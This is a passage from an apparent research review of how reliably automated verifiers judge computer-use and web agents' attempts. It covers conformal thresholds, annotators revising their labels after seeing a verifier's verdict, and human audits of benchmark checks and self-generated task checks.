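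The method was useful in tests on mathematics and question answering. On one set of questions, with α set to 40%, it flagged 78% of failures and 31% of successes. The unadjusted detector flagged 84% of failures but also 60% of successes, well over the 40% limit.

The guarantee depends on the labels being correct and on new attempts coming from the same source as the labelled ones. An agent that keeps learning on changing tasks breaks the second condition, so the designer would have to collect new labels and reset the threshold.

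### When reviewers change their minds

Audits usually compare a detector's verdicts with human verdicts, which also contain errors. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of real successes, a perfect detector will seem to have a 5% rate of false passes, so their review can't confirm a rate of 1%.

Rosset and colleagues' benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, shows how much the human judgments used to audit a detector can change after annotators see the detector's output. Outside annotators, usually two per attempt, judged 106 of the benchmark's attempts in two stages. They first recorded a judgment after seeing the task, the attempt and the Universal Verifier's rubric without any scores. They then saw the verifier's scores and verdict and said whether they agreed.

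The annotators reversed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%). In 31 cases they changed a success to a failure, in line with the verifier. Two other changes moved towards the verifier, and one moved away.

| Universal Verifier compared with | Labels before seeing its verdict | Labels after |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Successes rejected | 62% | 35% |
| Failures passed | 5% | 4% |

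The verifier's verdicts were the same in both columns. These figures imply that the share of attempts labelled successes fell from about 28% to about 16%, which removed many of the verifier's apparent false negatives.

Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One task was to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and an annotator gave it credit until the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the results. In another task, the agent listed services, not shown in any screenshot, at parcel pick-up points. The annotator realised they had assumed the services were there because such places normally offer them.

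Other changes may reflect anchoring, the tendency to move towards an answer one has just seen. The verifier supplied a confident argument, and the second stage asked the annotators whether they agreed with it instead of asking them to judge the attempt afresh. The fact that the changes were one-sided isn't strong evidence of anchoring, because most of the disagreements were over attempts that people had passed and the verifier had failed. But agreement between the annotators barely changed. They gave the same outcome label 80% of the time before and 83% after, and their kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. If the verifier had simply pointed out facts that anyone could confirm, the annotators would probably have agreed with each other noticeably more.

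The study can't separate the two effects, because every annotator saw the verifier's real verdict. A fair test would show some annotators a wrong verdict with a plausible argument and count how many adopted it. A designer can also send each disputed attempt to a new reviewer, with the relevant screenshots but no verdict from either side. Until then, it is safer to report both sets of labels. The verifier passes few failures under either set, but its recall depends heavily on which set is right.

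Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 attempts that experts had labelled as successes in AgentRewardBench, and disputed 8. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but chose a picture of a phone screen. With a sample of 30, the true share of disputed successes could be anywhere from 12% to 46%. Because the review covered only successes, it could lower the success rate but not raise it. Some of the disputes may also come from stricter guidelines.

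Hand-written programs can also reject successful attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of the checks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop benchmark. The audit found no false passes, but one annotator identified 37 successes that the programs had rejected and the other identified 35, with 34 in common. Some programs accepted only one of several valid ways to do a task. If a detector correctly passed those attempts, scoring it against the programs would understate its precision.

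### What self-training systems report

Published audits of systems that invent their own tasks vary widely. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) presents its generated programs as guaranteeing a deterministic verdict on each task. Determinism makes verdicts repeatable, but a program that checks the wrong thing will repeat its errors. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires each generated check to reject the starting state and accept a reference solution, and a separate stage then tests and repairs the checks. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 24,000 desktop tasks with programs to check them. One model reviews whether each task is clear and its program's logic is sound, and another tries the task in a live environment to see whether the program judges the result correctly. Steps like these can remove faulty checks, but they don't measure how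 often the remaining ones misjudge an agent.

Other teams compare a detector's verdicts with human judgments. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) found strong agreement on 100 generated tasks, then used its detector to train agents. For the system that generates command-line tasks, the audit found only two false passes and two false rejections in 200 examples. But those examples were altered solutions, and the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate is 7%.

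The older systems have similar gaps. PAE compared its judge's verdicts with people's on 200 attempts per model, and ZeroGUI measured precision and recall on a hand-labelled sample. OMNI-EPIC's user study reports only overall agreement, and SIMA 2's practice scores come from the same model that supplied the rewards.

These are single measurements, and most of them can't show whether a detector became less reliable as its agent learned. Gupta and Joshi found the same problem in the wider literature, where nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs. They recommend that researchers measure false positives and false negatives on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training, and report each rate separately with an uncertainty interval. For a system that invents its tasks, the sample from the end of training should also come from the tasks the proposer is writing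 by then.
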